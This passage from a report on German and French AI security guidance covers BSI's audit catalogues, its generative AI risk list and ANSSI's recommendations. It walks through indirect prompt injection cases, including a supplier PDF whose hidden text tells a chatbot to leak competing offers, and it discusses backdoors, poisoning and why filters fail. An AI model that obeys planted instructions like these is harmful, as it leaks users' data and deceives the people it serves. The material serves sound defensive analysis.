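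The customer can make that decision only if the report contains the figure. BSI wants providers to explain what form of robustness their service has, how far they can ensure it and what its limits are. But "92% robust" would mean little unless the report also gave the kind of alteration, the number of pictures and the model version.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sensibly recommends that auditors start with a clearly defined claim about robustness rather than with whatever test is available. For example, the camera's provider might claim that the classifier finds at least 90% of visible handguns when an attacker changes no more than a set amount of each picture. A customer could then see that the claim does not cover a T-shirt with a secret pattern. The paper also recommends linking the claim to the test settings and system version. Otherwise, a provider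 could retrain its model and keep quoting results from the old one.

### Published audits

Cognigy's chatbot platform was one of the first AI products to go through an AIC4 audit, in 2021. Deutsche Telekom had its own chatbot service audited the same year. PwC audited both, and Telekom's service runs on Cognigy's software, so the two audits are hardly independent trials of the catalogue. In their announcements, neither company gave a robustness figure or disclosed whether PwC had recorded any exceptions.

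There appears to be no public count of AIC4 audits. BSI cannot easily supply one, because auditors do not report to it. Cognigy wrote of "large demand" in May 2021, but it was promoting its own audit. KPMG's offer suggests some market remains.

### Why neural networks resist audit

BSI has also worked with Germany's association of technical inspection companies (TÜV) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin to study how far AI systems can be audited. Their first joint paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, came out three months after AIC4. In it, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) found that the strategies, tools and standards for such audits were either still in development or not ready for practical use.

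One reason AI systems are hard to audit is that they have too many possible inputs to test. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so testers can try only a tiny selection. Auditors of conventional software can also read the code, but a neural network often has more than 100 million parameters, and people usually can't work out from them why it gives a particular answer. Decision trees are easier to inspect in principle, though Berghoff and colleagues conceded that a large one may be just as unreadable in practice.

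The way developers build neural networks also leaves less to audit. They rely on intuition and experience, adjusting the settings and restarting the training until the model performs well enough. To save money, they often start with someone else's model or data. If the system keeps learning after its release, an auditor must also decide when an earlier evaluation is no longer valid.

Formal verification could replace some testing with proof, but not for large networks. Berghoff and colleagues therefore raised the possibility of accepting AI that merely performs better than people or older software. But they noted that a system can be better on average and still much worse for some groups, as with skin cancer detection for black patients. Average performance is even less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for the inputs on which the system does worst.

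### The certification readiness matrix

The partners' second paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), proposes a "Certification Readiness Matrix" for tracking what auditors can check. Its rows are the stages of the AI lifecycle and the system's surroundings, such as the organisation that uses it, and its columns are seven technical properties. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit possible) to 10 (full audit possible). The score rates the available audit methods, so a low score does not mean that a system is insecure.

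| Property | What an auditor would check | State of audit methods in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records of data, design decisions and operation | Among the most advanced |
| Risk management | How the organisation finds and reduces risks | Among the most advanced |
| Performance | Results on suitable measures | Partly advanced |
| Security | Resistance to attacks | Most work still open |
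| Safety | Protection of people and property from harm | Most work still open |
| Robustness | Behaviour under natural variations in the input | Most work still open |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand a decision | Most work still open |

For example, an auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer recorded the source of each training image. This check belongs in the cell for data and traceability. Checking whether the images contain a backdoor belongs in the security column of the same row and is much harder.

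The published scores are weak evidence. Berghoff and colleagues derived them from ten talks at an October 2021 workshop, and the speakers had never seen the matrix. The researchers scored the individual applications by intuition, then took the highest score for each cell. If auditors could check one system's records well but not its robustness, and another's robustness but not its records, the combined matrix would show high scores for both. Its scores may therefore be higher than any single system could achieve.

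They acknowledged these limits and planned to write proper scoring rules within a year. In slides for an ENISA conference, BSI (2023) presented the matrix with additional dimensions, such as the conditions of a particular use. BSI's overview of its AI work includes no later paper from the workshops.

The broad pattern is still believable, because auditors can draw on decades of conventional practice when they assess traceability and risk management. The pattern also shows a limit of AIC4. SR-02 is in the catalogue's section on security and robustness, but checking it mostly means auditing risk management, one of the easiest areas in the matrix to audit.

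### Known tests and new attacks

An auditor can only test a model against attacks that somebody has already invented, so a pass does not show that the model will resist new ones. This is partly true of ordinary software too, but a programmer can often find the faulty line and fix it, whereas a network retrained on one kind of altered picture may still misclassify a slightly different kind. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues acknowledged that no defence or combination of defences could reliably prevent adaptive attacks. Researchers have broken many defences since then, which supports that conclusion.

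In its answers on AIC4, BSI calls the extent to which robustness can be audited an "open question". It offers no test for unknown attacks, but suggests several ways to manage without one.

The 2021 paper's most convincing recommendation is to make an AI system's task easier by choosing favourable conditions, and it accepts that a risk analysis may rule out AI in a critical application altogether. A camera that reads labels on a conveyor belt, for example, sees similar objects in the same light, and outsiders cannot get near it, so there is less to test and less opportunity for attack. This approach does not help much with a driverless car or a public chatbot, which have to cope with whatever they encounter.

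Developers can also choose a simpler model. At the 2021 workshop, researchers from Vienna and MIT presented a system that keeps a car in its lane using only a few artificial neurons, modelled on the nervous system of a worm. They reported that people can understand in detail how it steers. However, the system still relies on conventional neural networks to reduce the camera image to 32 values for the small network. Those conventional networks remain hard to audit, and an attacker could still target them.

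BSI also recommends several layers of defence. For example, if an altered image fools a camera's gun-detection classifier, a guard watching the screen may still notice the gun. Layers outside the model are more valuable here because combinations of defences inside it have not stopped adaptive attacks.

The partners' longer-term answer is research. Formal verification would meet the objection directly, because a proof covers every change to an input within a stated limit, including changes no attacker has thought of. It would not cover changes beyond that limit. Explanation methods are less promising. BSI warned in a 2025 paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, that explanations computed after a decision have problems that make their use in assessments questionable.

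For now, AIC4 openly leaves the remaining risk with the customer. But a small company that buys an AI service may be no better able than the auditor to judge how the service would withstand a new attack. An AIC4 report can support the conclusion that a provider looked for known attacks and responded to them, but not that the model is secure.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* proposes that standards set common rules for evidence, reporting and reassessment instead of mandating a single test or threshold. Developers could tune their models to a mandatory test, and customers would then learn even less from a pass about how a model withstands other attacks.

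### Criteria for data, banks and ministries

In 2025 BSI turned to narrower catalogues, including QUAIDAL, a draft on the quality of training data. It defines ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and supports them with 143 metrics and methods, according to heise's *Data quality*. For each criterion, it identifies the relevant parts of the data, then practical steps, and then ways to measure the result.

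For the hospital that predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight, the criterion might be representativeness. The relevant data would include each patient's age and sex. The measure could be to compare the training records with the patients the hospital treats, and the metric could be the difference in the share of women over 80. If these women make up 15% of patients but 4% of the records, the hospital could collect more of their records or give the existing ones more weight.

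This is more concrete than AIC4's requirement for suitable data, and it gives an auditor something to calculate. But it is a poor defence against deliberate poisoning. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model, and they are far too small a share of its training text to noticeably change a measure of representativeness. An attacker also has good reason to make the poisoned examples look ordinary.

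For banks and insurers, BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) combines criteria with suggested methods and tools for technical tests and document checks, and describes a process for applying them. An examiner of a credit-scoring model might read the bank's reasons for choosing the model, then make small changes to loan applications to see whether the scores shift sharply. BSI wrote the catalogue in English because it expected readers from financial institutions across the EU.

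The catalogue is meant to help institutions apply the AI Act. According to the consultancy iason (2025), BSI mapped each criterion to the relevant articles of the Act. That should save a bank some work, but following the catalogue does not by itself show that the bank complies. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, the security company usd welcomed this catalogue and BSI's criteria for generative AI in the federal administration as the first such catalogues for particular sectors.

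The two settings need different evidence. A bank that trains its own scoring model can measure the quality of its training data. A ministry that rents a commercial language model rarely has access to the training data, so it has to rely more on the supplier's documents, tests of the finished application and limits on what the model can reach. BSI's separate guide to generative AI describes the risks to such an application.

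No published results from audits under either sector catalogue, or figures on how many institutions use them, show whether the criteria find problems that other checks miss.

### From AIC4 to A5

BSI has not revised AIC4 since 2021. In its answers about the catalogue, BSI says it decided against an update because international work on test criteria and methods was still changing quickly. Its general AI page still describes the criteria as regularly revised, which appears to be out of date.

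C5:2026 replaces the 2020 edition of the cloud catalogue that the AI catalogue builds on. Its additions include more precise rules for containers (packages that hold a program and what it needs to run) and for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A provider that wants both audits now has to combine the new cloud catalogue with an AI catalogue that predates ChatGPT.

AIC4's likely successor is the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that BSI released a draft in German in July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August. The draft is for developers, providers and operators of AI in general, so it covers much more than cloud services. Its first criteria form a basic module that applies to any technology or use. The audit method, like AIC4's, follows C5 and ISAE 3000.

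A general module makes sense for risk management and record-keeping, which differ little between a chatbot and a scanner, but it can't specify how to test either one for robustness. The 2021 paper recommended starting with selected uses, collecting the criteria and tools that worked, and generalising from those. BSI's finance catalogue fits that plan, but A5 starts with the general module.

BSI's criteria could also gain more legal force. In a statement on Germany's bill to implement the AI Act, BSI (2026) said that it and the Federal Network Agency would jointly write binding specifications for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. BSI would also become the notifying authority for high-risk biometric AI and would approve the bodies that assess such systems.

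## BSI's list of risks in generative models

A ministry that rents a language model can ask its supplier for audit reports, but it still has to work out what could go wrong in its own use of the model. BSI wrote a guide for this step, *Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025). It describes 28 risks and 20 countermeasures, and a matrix links the two. BSI doesn't claim the list is complete and expects readers to use it as a basis for their own risk analysis.

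BSI did a small analysis of this kind for the guide itself, because it used a language model to help translate the guide into English. The German text was already public, so the model's operator could not learn anything confidential from it. Staff proofread the translation to check for fabricated content.

### Three editions

The first edition, BSI's *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), came out in German on 3 May and in English on 15 May. It covered only language models.

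Version 1.1 appeared in German in spring 2024 as BSI's *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024). Despite the broader title, it still covered only language models. BSI moved the countermeasures into a single chapter, because many of them work against several risks, and added the matrix and diagrams of the lifecycle. In the English version, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) also replaced "adversarial attacks" with "evasion attacks". They followed NIST and noted that people tend to use the older term for all AI-specific attacks.

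Version 2.0, dated 17 January 2025, added coverage of image and video generators. It lists the same number of risks as version 1.1 because BSI merged two pairs of risks and added two new ones. The new risks are knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false content in the documents a model consults, and poisoning through programs that edit an input before it reaches the model.

BSI also renumbered the risks to follow the lifecycle. R25 was indirect prompt injection in the 2024 edition but is the extraction of chats and stored documents in the 2025 edition, so a company that refers to "R25" in its records has to state the edition. The guide includes a conversion table.

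Of the 28 risks on BSI's list, 21 apply to text, image and video models, six apply only to text models, and one applies to text and image models. Much of the material added for images and video is about faked evidence, blackmail and copied artworks. Attackers can also hide written instructions in a picture or a single frame of a video.

BSI does not appear to have published a later edition than the January 2025 release. It promised continuous updates on its web page for the guide, *Generative AI Models* (2025), and mentioned audio generators as a possible addition. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists nothing after that release in its entry, *Federal Office for Information Security adopted guidelines on generative artificial intelligence models* (2025).

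Parts of the guide are becoming outdated. It doesn't list agents as a separate risk, although it warns about applications that can act on a model's output. It also repeats the 2024 edition's judgement that generative AI could hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise, and that there was no evidence of a noticeable increase in malware. By November 2026, ENISA was warning that AI was industrialising cyberattacks.

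### Ordinary use, misuse and attacks

BSI groups the risks by origin. Nine can arise when people use a model as intended, seven when they use a working model for harmful purposes, and twelve when someone attacks the model or the application around it. BSI also assigns the risks to lifecycle stages (planning, data, development and operation) and notes that the right stage can vary with the use. The last column of this table is an interpretation of BSI's descriptions of how each risk arises.

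| Group | Risks | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | R1 dependence on the developer or operator | Planning |
| | R3 wrong responses to inputs; R4 poor or invented output; R5 problematic or biased output; R6 insecure program code | Data and development, with effects in operation |
| | R2 inputs that do not stay confidential; R7 output that nobody can reproduce or explain; R8 too much trust in output | Operation |
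| | R9 model collapse | Data |
| Misuse | R10 fake content; R11 false identities; R12 gathering knowledge for crime; R13 identifying people in anonymised data; R14 writing malware; R15 placing malware where a model may recommend it; R16 making an application run harmful code | Operation |
| Poisoning | R17 training data | Data |
| | R19 the model itself; R20 the evaluation model | Development |
| | R18 the knowledge base; R21 programs that edit inputs | Operation |
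| Privacy attacks | R22 reconstructing training data; R23 reversing embeddings; R24 copying the model; R25 extracting chats, instructions and stored documents | Operation |
| Evasion | R26 direct prompt manipulation; R27 disguising text from automated checks; R28 indirect prompt injection | Operation |

Training models on other models' output can cause model collapse, in which their own output may become repetitive or incoherent. An evaluation model scores another model's answers during training, so an attacker who corrupts the scores can change what the other model learns. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent text or images, and an attacker who steals them can sometimes recover the original content.

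The line between misuse and attacks is not always clear. BSI counts R16 as misuse because the model is being used normally, to write code. But the victim is the company whose application runs the code, and BSI notes that prompt injection is often involved. A security team that read only the chapter on attacks would miss R16.

### The matrix of countermeasures

A cross in the matrix means a countermeasure makes a risk less likely or limits the damage. Letters show whether each countermeasure is for developers, operators or users. BSI uses "should" for strong recommendations and "can" for optional ones.

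For example, the row for R8, too much trust in output, has two crosses, one for methods that explain how a model reached its answer and one for informing users about the model's weaknesses. Choosing the model and its operator carefully has a cross for every risk except R8, and comprehensive testing has one for 25 of the 28 risks.

A company that rents a model can't carry out all of these countermeasures itself. Four are for developers alone: managing the training data, protecting its integrity, ensuring its quality and preventing theft of the model. The customer can only ask about these, and BSI supplies questions for choosing a model, such as where the training data came from, how the developer tested the model, which risks remain and who is liable.

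The crosses do not show how well a countermeasure works. Indirect prompt injection has 12 crosses, more than most risks, yet BSI warns that nobody can reliably prevent it. Knowledge poisoning has only four, and none is for controlling who may add documents to the knowledge base. BSI leaves this to conventional access controls, which it recommends separately along with its cloud and AI audit catalogues.

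Countermeasures can also create risks. Retrieval-augmented generation, which lets the office assistant answer from company documents, reduces invented answers but also creates a knowledge base that an attacker could poison.

### The 2023 warning on indirect prompt injection

BSI addressed indirect prompt injection within months of its discovery. Researchers at the German security research centre CISPA first reported the problem in February 2023, and according to CISPA, their work prompted BSI to publish on it. Their study, *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), explains how attackers can remotely control an application by planting instructions in data that its model is likely to retrieve.

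In July 2023 BSI issued a cybersecurity warning, published in English as *Indirect Prompt Injections*. BSI said language models have difficulty telling instructions from data because human language can be used both to convey information and to give commands. It called the vulnerability "an intrinsic weakness of the current technology".

The damage depends on what the application can do. According to BSI, an attacker could distort a summary, make a chatbot ask for credit card details, or extract earlier messages from a chat. An agent running on a user's computer could give the attacker full control of the machine. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks, and BSI has reproduced some of them.

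Users usually can't protect themselves by checking the source. The instructions may be invisible or encoded, and a website can send a chatbot different text from what a human visitor sees.

BSI advised keeping untrusted sources away from the model or having a person approve critical actions. It said developers should give the model as few functions as possible, and could run its actions in an isolated environment or make them reversible. They could also hire testers to simulate attacks. BSI knew of no reliable defence that did not significantly limit what the application could do, and said no best practices existed yet.

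### The 2025 paper on evasion

In November 2025 BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, which addresses the same problem in more detail. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection and other manipulated inputs. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that BSI wrote it mainly for developers and IT managers who run a model someone else trained. According to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026), BSI compiled the countermeasures from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries include them. Their availability makes them practical but does not show how many attacks they stop.

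Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs* describes countermeasures at four levels: the model and its inputs, data and execution, external interactions, and the organisation. Some of the main countermeasures follow, with the reasons each is incomplete.

| Countermeasure | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompts | Markers separate the operator's instructions from outside text | The model reads the markers and the text together and may still obey the text |
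| Filters | Software checks inputs and outputs for malicious content | Attackers can reword or encode the content |
| Further training | The model learns to resist examples of attacks | New attacks may differ from the examples |
| Minimal rights and isolation | The model can reach and do only what its task requires | An attack can still abuse whatever the task requires |
| User confirmation | A person approves an action before it happens | A manipulated model may argue convincingly for approval |
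| Two models | One model reads outside text but cannot act; another can act but does not read that text | The model that reads can still pass on false information |
| Planning before execution | The system breaks a task into steps that it can check | Outside text can still distort the content of a permitted step |

Structured prompts, filters and further training are all meant to stop the model from following malicious instructions. They can fail because they depend on the model or filter recognising the attack, which an attacker can keep rewording. Limiting the model's rights is more dependable because it works even when the model follows a malicious instruction, but it also reduces functionality. For example, removing an assistant's ability to send email prevents attackers from misusing it, but also prevents the assistant from replying to customers by email.

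BSI's suggested baseline includes structured prompts, minimal rights to act, and labels that identify model-generated data and show what a decision was based on. Minimal rights are probably the most valuable of these. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which BSI wrote with ANSSI, also recommends limiting access rights.

BSI warned that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against these attacks, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Hussain likewise reports that there is no complete solution, so providers combine several layers of defense.

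### An assistant that summarises email

Alt and colleagues warn that the consequences can be very critical when a language model processes insecure sources, has access to sensitive information and has a channel through which that information can leak. An assistant that summarises employees' incoming email cannot avoid the first two conditions, because anyone can send it text and many of the emails are confidential. A company using such an assistant should therefore concentrate on closing the channel.

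It could begin with six of the 28 risks:

| Risk | What could happen | Countermeasures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R28 indirect prompt injection | An email contains instructions for the model | Remove invisible text, mark the email as data, give the assistant no right to send, delete or buy anything, test it with simulated attacks | A false summary |
| R25 extraction of chats and stored data | The assistant reveals one email's content to the sender of another | Process each email separately, show summaries as plain text without images or links | Leaks through faults in the surrounding software |
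| R2 inputs that do not stay confidential | The provider reads the emails or trains on them | Check the provider's terms, exclude sensitive mailboxes | Trust in the provider |
| R4 poor or invented output | The summary omits a deadline | Test on old emails, read the original before acting | Occasional errors |
| R8 too much trust in output | Employees stop opening the originals | Train staff, link each summary to its email inside the mail program | Habit and time pressure |
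| R1 dependence on the operator | The provider changes or withdraws the model | Ask about versions before signing, repeat the tests after changes | Interruptions |

The ban on images matters because a mail program that loads an image from an outside server can pass information to that server. Alt and colleagues mention this as one way for an indirect prompt injection to leak data.

The company can set some risks aside. R6 and R16 hardly matter because the assistant does not write code, and it has no knowledge base to poison. Protecting the training data and the model is mostly the provider's job, although the company should ask about it. If the company later trained the model on its own emails, it would have to add the reconstruction of training data to its list of risks.

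Even with these measures, an attacker can make the assistant summarise the attacker's own email falsely. This may be more harmful than a lie in the email itself, because employees may trust a summary from their company's software more than a message from a stranger, and the summary could leave out odd wording that would have made them suspicious. They also may not notice the manipulation, because they cannot see why the model wrote what it did. Reading the original before making a payment would prevent much of the harm, but an employee who opens every email gains little from the assistant.

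Processing each email separately also prevents the assistant from combining a long exchange into one summary or listing the day's most urgent messages. If the company wants those functions, the assistant must process emails together, and one malicious email could then affect what it reports about the others.

The risk would rise sharply if the assistant could also reply. The company could require employees to approve each message, and the approval screen could show which part of the incoming email led to the reply, as Alt and colleagues suggest. But an employee with 80 replies to review may still approve them without reading them, so leaving out the reply function is safer for a first version.

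### False and biased output beside attacks

BSI lists invented and biased output in the same numbered series as poisoning and prompt injection. This grouping makes practical sense because 11 of the 12 countermeasures marked in the matrix for indirect prompt injection are also marked for poor or invented output. A company that handled the two problems completely separately would plan much of the same testing, filtering and checking twice.

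The causes can also overlap. The 2024 edition listed a separate risk for models that mistake ordinary text for an instruction. BSI merged it into "incorrect response to inputs" in 2025 because it considered the mistake one kind of wrong response. A harmless sentence such as "please forward this to all colleagues" could trigger the same error as an attack. BSI's 2023 warning recommended human approval partly because models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them.

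Bias is harder to classify, but it can affect the email assistant. Alt and colleagues note that language models may respond wrongly to spelling mistakes, foreign words and unusual sentences. The assistant might therefore be less accurate when it summarises complaints from customers who are not fluent in German. A security team that looked only for attacks would have no reason to check for this, because no attacker is involved.

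BSI also avoids the FAICP's problem of calling bias a threat. It uses the broader word "risk" and records whether each risk comes from ordinary use, misuse or an attack.

The countermeasure "comprehensive tests" has a cross in both rows, but a test can be less informative about prompt injection. If the company tests its assistant on 1,000 typical old emails and finds 20 serious mistakes, it can expect a rate of around 2% on similar emails. The test provides no such estimate for prompt injection, because an attacker will look for a wording that works.

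The broad list also makes the guide longer for readers who want only security advice. A company may care about both copyright problems and insecure code, but its lawyers would handle the copyright problems and its developers would handle the code.

### A list without priorities

BSI does not rank the 28 risks or estimate how likely they are. Dependence on the developer comes first because it arises early in the lifecycle. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI*, the Top 10 for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, identifies the most critical risks. An IT manager can start at the top of such a list.

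BSI's defence is that the order of the risks depends on the use. It took the same view of legislation in 2023, when it told the German parliament's digital committee that rules for generative AI should depend on the risk and the application. The argument has some force, because indirect prompt injection is among the most serious risks for an email assistant but hardly matters to an advertising agency whose staff write all the prompts for an image generator. Copying a protected artwork is a greater risk for the agency.

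But this only rules out a single ranking for everyone. BSI could have ranked the risks for a few common applications, such as a public chatbot, an internal search tool and an image generator. That would help small organisations most, because they are the least likely to have someone who can turn 28 descriptions into a risk analysis. Without a ranking, they may rank the risks themselves by counting crosses in the matrix, which would put knowledge poisoning near the bottom because it has few countermeasures.

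The paper on evasion partly answers the objection. Its baseline lists the countermeasures developers should adopt first, its checklist covers the rest, and its use cases show how the measures fit into a system. But it ranks defences against only one family of attacks, so a company with a limited budget still has to decide whether to spend it on resisting prompt injection, moving confidential email to a more trustworthy provider or reducing ordinary mistakes.

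## ANSSI's recommendations for building a generative AI system

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* is about architecture, meaning which parts a system has, who can reach them and where to put barriers, whereas BSI arranged its guide to generative AI by risk. The French guide contains 35 recommendations for companies and public bodies that use language models to answer questions, summarise or search documents, or write code. ANSSI published it in French on 29 April 2024, under the number ANSSI-PA-102, and in English on 27 September.

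The French text of ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024) prevails if it conflicts with the English version. Only the French version has a notice that the recommendations are not normative unless a regulation provides otherwise. Both versions rule out critical actions by an AI system without human control, but the French examples of such actions include any "direct" impact on people, while the English ones mention only "physical" impact. Refusing somebody a housing benefit would count as critical under the French wording, but perhaps not under the English.

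### A reference system in three phases

In ANSSI's example system, a user's question first passes through an input filter. Software then looks for related passages in a vector database, which stores documents as embeddings so that it can find text with a similar meaning. The model uses the question and these passages to write an answer, which an output filter checks. Plugins may connect the system to other applications, such as email. ANSSI accepts that some systems will lack some of these parts.

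The system goes through three phases, and can return to the first whenever the model needs retraining:

- In training, developers choose the data and produce the model. Retraining usually repeats only the last steps, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples.
- In deployment, they integrate the model with the other parts and test the result.
- In production, people use it. This phase gives attacks on a running model a proper place, which ENISA's lifecycles lacked.

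Different companies may be responsible for different phases. A company that rents a finished model does not train it, but the supplier could have added a backdoor by training the model to misbehave in response to a particular query. ANSSI suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications. The second option is safer because an audit can easily miss a backdoor.

### Manipulation, infection and exfiltration

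ANSSI took its three classes of attack from CNIL, France's data protection authority.

| Class | Phase | What the attacker does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Production | Sends malicious queries | Unexpected answers, dangerous actions, denial of service |
| Infection | Training | Alters training data or inserts a backdoor | A model that misbehaves later |
| Exfiltration | Production | Steals information from the running system | Loss of training data, users' data or the model's parameters |

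Two of the guide's six attack scenarios do not fit these classes well. In one, the attacker takes over an outside testing service and sends false results just before deployment. This is too late to count as infection, which by definition happens during training. In the other, the attacker controls an outside source that the system consults and uses it to send the system a link to a malicious website. This is closest to manipulation, but the user's query is not malicious. Indirect prompt injection is hard to classify for the same reason.

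ANSSI added traceability to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Traceability means being able to establish who did what on the system and why the model gave a certain answer, which investigators need to know after an incident.

### The recommendations by function

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| General | R1 to R17 |
| Training | R18 to R21 |
| Deployment | R22 to R24 |
| Production | R25 to R29 |
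| AI coding aids | R30 to R32 |
| Services open to the public | R33 |
| Other companies' AI services | R34 and R35 |

ANSSI recommends that a company analyse the risks before training starts. It should map the libraries, data sources and connected applications, identify which parts will handle its own data, settle what each supplier is responsible for, and work out what harm a wrong or malicious answer could cause. ANSSI suggests its own method, EBIOS Risk Manager. It would make sense for a company that rents a model to do this analysis before choosing one.

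**Sources and file formats.** ANSSI recommends that a company rate how far it trusts each outside library and dataset. The company should store models in formats that keep parameters apart from executable code, such as safetensors, and ban pickle, because loading a pickle file can run hidden code. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the parameters themselves. The company should also check the hashes of training data and model files. A hash is a short code that changes when the file changes, so it reveals later tampering but not poisoning that occurred before the hash was computed.

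ANSSI recommends giving each phase its own network, servers, storage and accounts, so that an intruder in the training environment cannot easily move to production. It also recommends that administrators use dedicated accounts and workstations, and that operations such as retraining or connecting a new application require approval. ANSSI advises against models that learn from their users in real time, and prefers offline retraining on data that developers have selected and tested.

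**Tests.** Before deployment, specialists attack the system, using ordinary penetration tests as well as attempts to fool or copy the model.

ANSSI recommends an input filter to block malicious queries and queries unrelated to the system's purpose. It also recommends an output filter to remove sensitive information and details of the model, and to limit the length of answers. Answers should be plain text without probability scores.

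Under ANSSI's recommendations, a person must approve any critical action by the system, such as a bank transfer or a change to the network. ANSSI also strongly recommends limiting or prohibiting automatic actions of any kind when the system handles input that the company doesn't control, such as emails or web pages.

**Logs.** The system records each question, what the software did to it, the documents and plugins it used, and the answer.

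ANSSI recommends giving staff a way to do their work without AI if the system fails. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre that brings together companies and public bodies, covers all 35 ANSSI recommendations in its *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). For this one, its working group proposes rehearsing outages, providing a way to switch the model off, and having the affected department formally approve the fallback.

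### A chatbot for confidential documents

ANSSI explains that nobody can manage access rights inside a trained neural network, and recommends assuming that anyone who can use a model can potentially extract its training data, so a model is as sensitive as the data used to train it. A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its contracts, suppliers' offers and board papers should train the model only on documents that every user may read, and keep the board papers in a vector database, where it can control access.

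Two things then go wrong. A warehouse employee asks the chatbot which sites will close next year, and the answer is in a board paper the employee isn't allowed to open. A supplier sends an offer as a PDF with hidden text instructing the chatbot to email competing offers to the supplier, and a buyer who is allowed to read all the offers asks the chatbot to compare them.

| Barrier | The employee's question | The supplier's PDF |
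|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | The model never learned the plan, so it cannot repeat it | No effect, because the PDF arrives through the search |
| Rating of sources | No effect, because the plan is a genuine company document | The company may keep suppliers' files in a separate database |
| Access rights | The search skips the board paper | The chatbot can read what the buyer can, including competing offers |
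| Input filter | Probably lets the question through, because it sounds ordinary | Misses the hidden text if it checks only the buyer's question |
| Output filter | May catch a project's code name, but not a paraphrase | May remove a malicious link |
| Limits on actions | No effect | The chatbot cannot send the email without approval |
| Log | Shows who asked | Shows which passage contained the instructions |

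Access rights are the main safeguard against the chatbot revealing the closure plan to the employee. Campus Cyber suggests giving the chatbot the same rights as the person asking, restricting the chatbot's own account, or combining the two. These measures work only if the rights are set correctly. If a director saved a copy of the plan in a shared folder, the chatbot will find it much faster than a colleague would.

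The plan could also leak through retraining. When a director asks the chatbot about the closures, the question and answer contain the same secret as the board paper. If the company trains the next version on past conversations, that version may reveal the secret to everybody. ANSSI therefore wants the company to reconsider who is allowed to know what whenever it retrains the model. The conversation logs also need protection because they contain the secret, and the GDPR limits how long the company can keep them.

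Access rights help much less against the PDF, because the attack uses the buyer's own rights. The limit on actions matters most here, since the buyer would have to approve an email that sends one supplier's prices to another, and would probably notice. Network filtering adds some protection if the chatbot can connect only to approved addresses.

The input filter is a weak point in the guide because ANSSI describes it as a check on users' queries. The company should also run retrieved passages through it. Campus Cyber's advice on rating outside data does include looking for instructions meant to hijack the model, although attackers can reword those instructions.

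None of the barriers reliably prevents a simpler attack, in which the hidden text tells the chatbot to rank this supplier first. The buyer then gets a plausible but biased comparison. If somebody becomes suspicious later, the log can help, because ANSSI wants it to record the user's question separately from the full text the model received.

### Coding aids, public services and outside tools

AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities, or backdoors if an attacker has compromised the model. ANSSI recommends that companies prevent generated code from running or entering a shared repository automatically, and that they check any libraries the code refers to. This check has become more important since 2024. According to *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from ANSSI's incident response centre, CERT-FR, attackers look for package names that models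 have invented and publish malicious packages under those names.

ANSSI also strongly recommends not using AI to write whole functions or scripts for encryption, access rights or the processing of sensitive data. Campus Cyber would enforce this through licences, giving developers a coding assistant only after training and giving none to those on critical projects. Later in 2024, ANSSI and BSI covered coding assistants in more detail in their joint paper.

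The French state has since made rules of this kind binding on itself. DINUM, the government's digital directorate, issued *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026) on 3 December with ANSSI's support. The doctrine sets 17 mandatory rules for software development on state systems. Developers may rely heavily on an AI agent to write and review code, but a person must approve every change. The doctrine requires stronger guarantees for critical code, which appears more permissive than the 2024 advice.

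For services open to the public, ANSSI recommends training only on public data, requiring users to log in, analysing all queries, checking answers before users see them, and defending against floods of traffic. It advises against using the company's internal staff directory for the logins. Training on public data is the most effective of these measures, because a model cannot leak data it was not trained on. The login is harder to justify for a town's tourist information chatbot, where it would deter visitors and protect very little.

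The strictest rule covers outside tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepL. Staff must never give them sensitive data, which includes personal data, contracts, financial information and passwords. Taken literally, this means an employee may not use DeepL to translate a letter that contains a customer's address.

CERT-FR cites Samsung employees who disclosed information on chip technology through ChatGPT in 2023, and more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts that criminals compromised in 2022 and 2023. But banning public tools may not change much on its own. *IA générative en entreprise* (Loupia, 2026) reports a survey of 684 employees of small and medium-sized firms in eight countries, in which 64% used AI tools that management had not approved. The security company WatchGuard ran the survey and has an interest in alarming figures, but even half that share would be a problem. Campus Cyber sensibly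 combines blocking public tools with offering staff a similar model inside the company.

The guide is also unclear about paid business services. R34 rules out sending sensitive data to a service the company doesn't control, but R35 recommends reviewing, for instance monthly, what such tools can access in the company's email, documents and code, which almost always contain sensitive data. ANSSI does not explain whether a contract that forbids the provider from keeping the data or training on it would resolve the conflict.

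### The cost of separation

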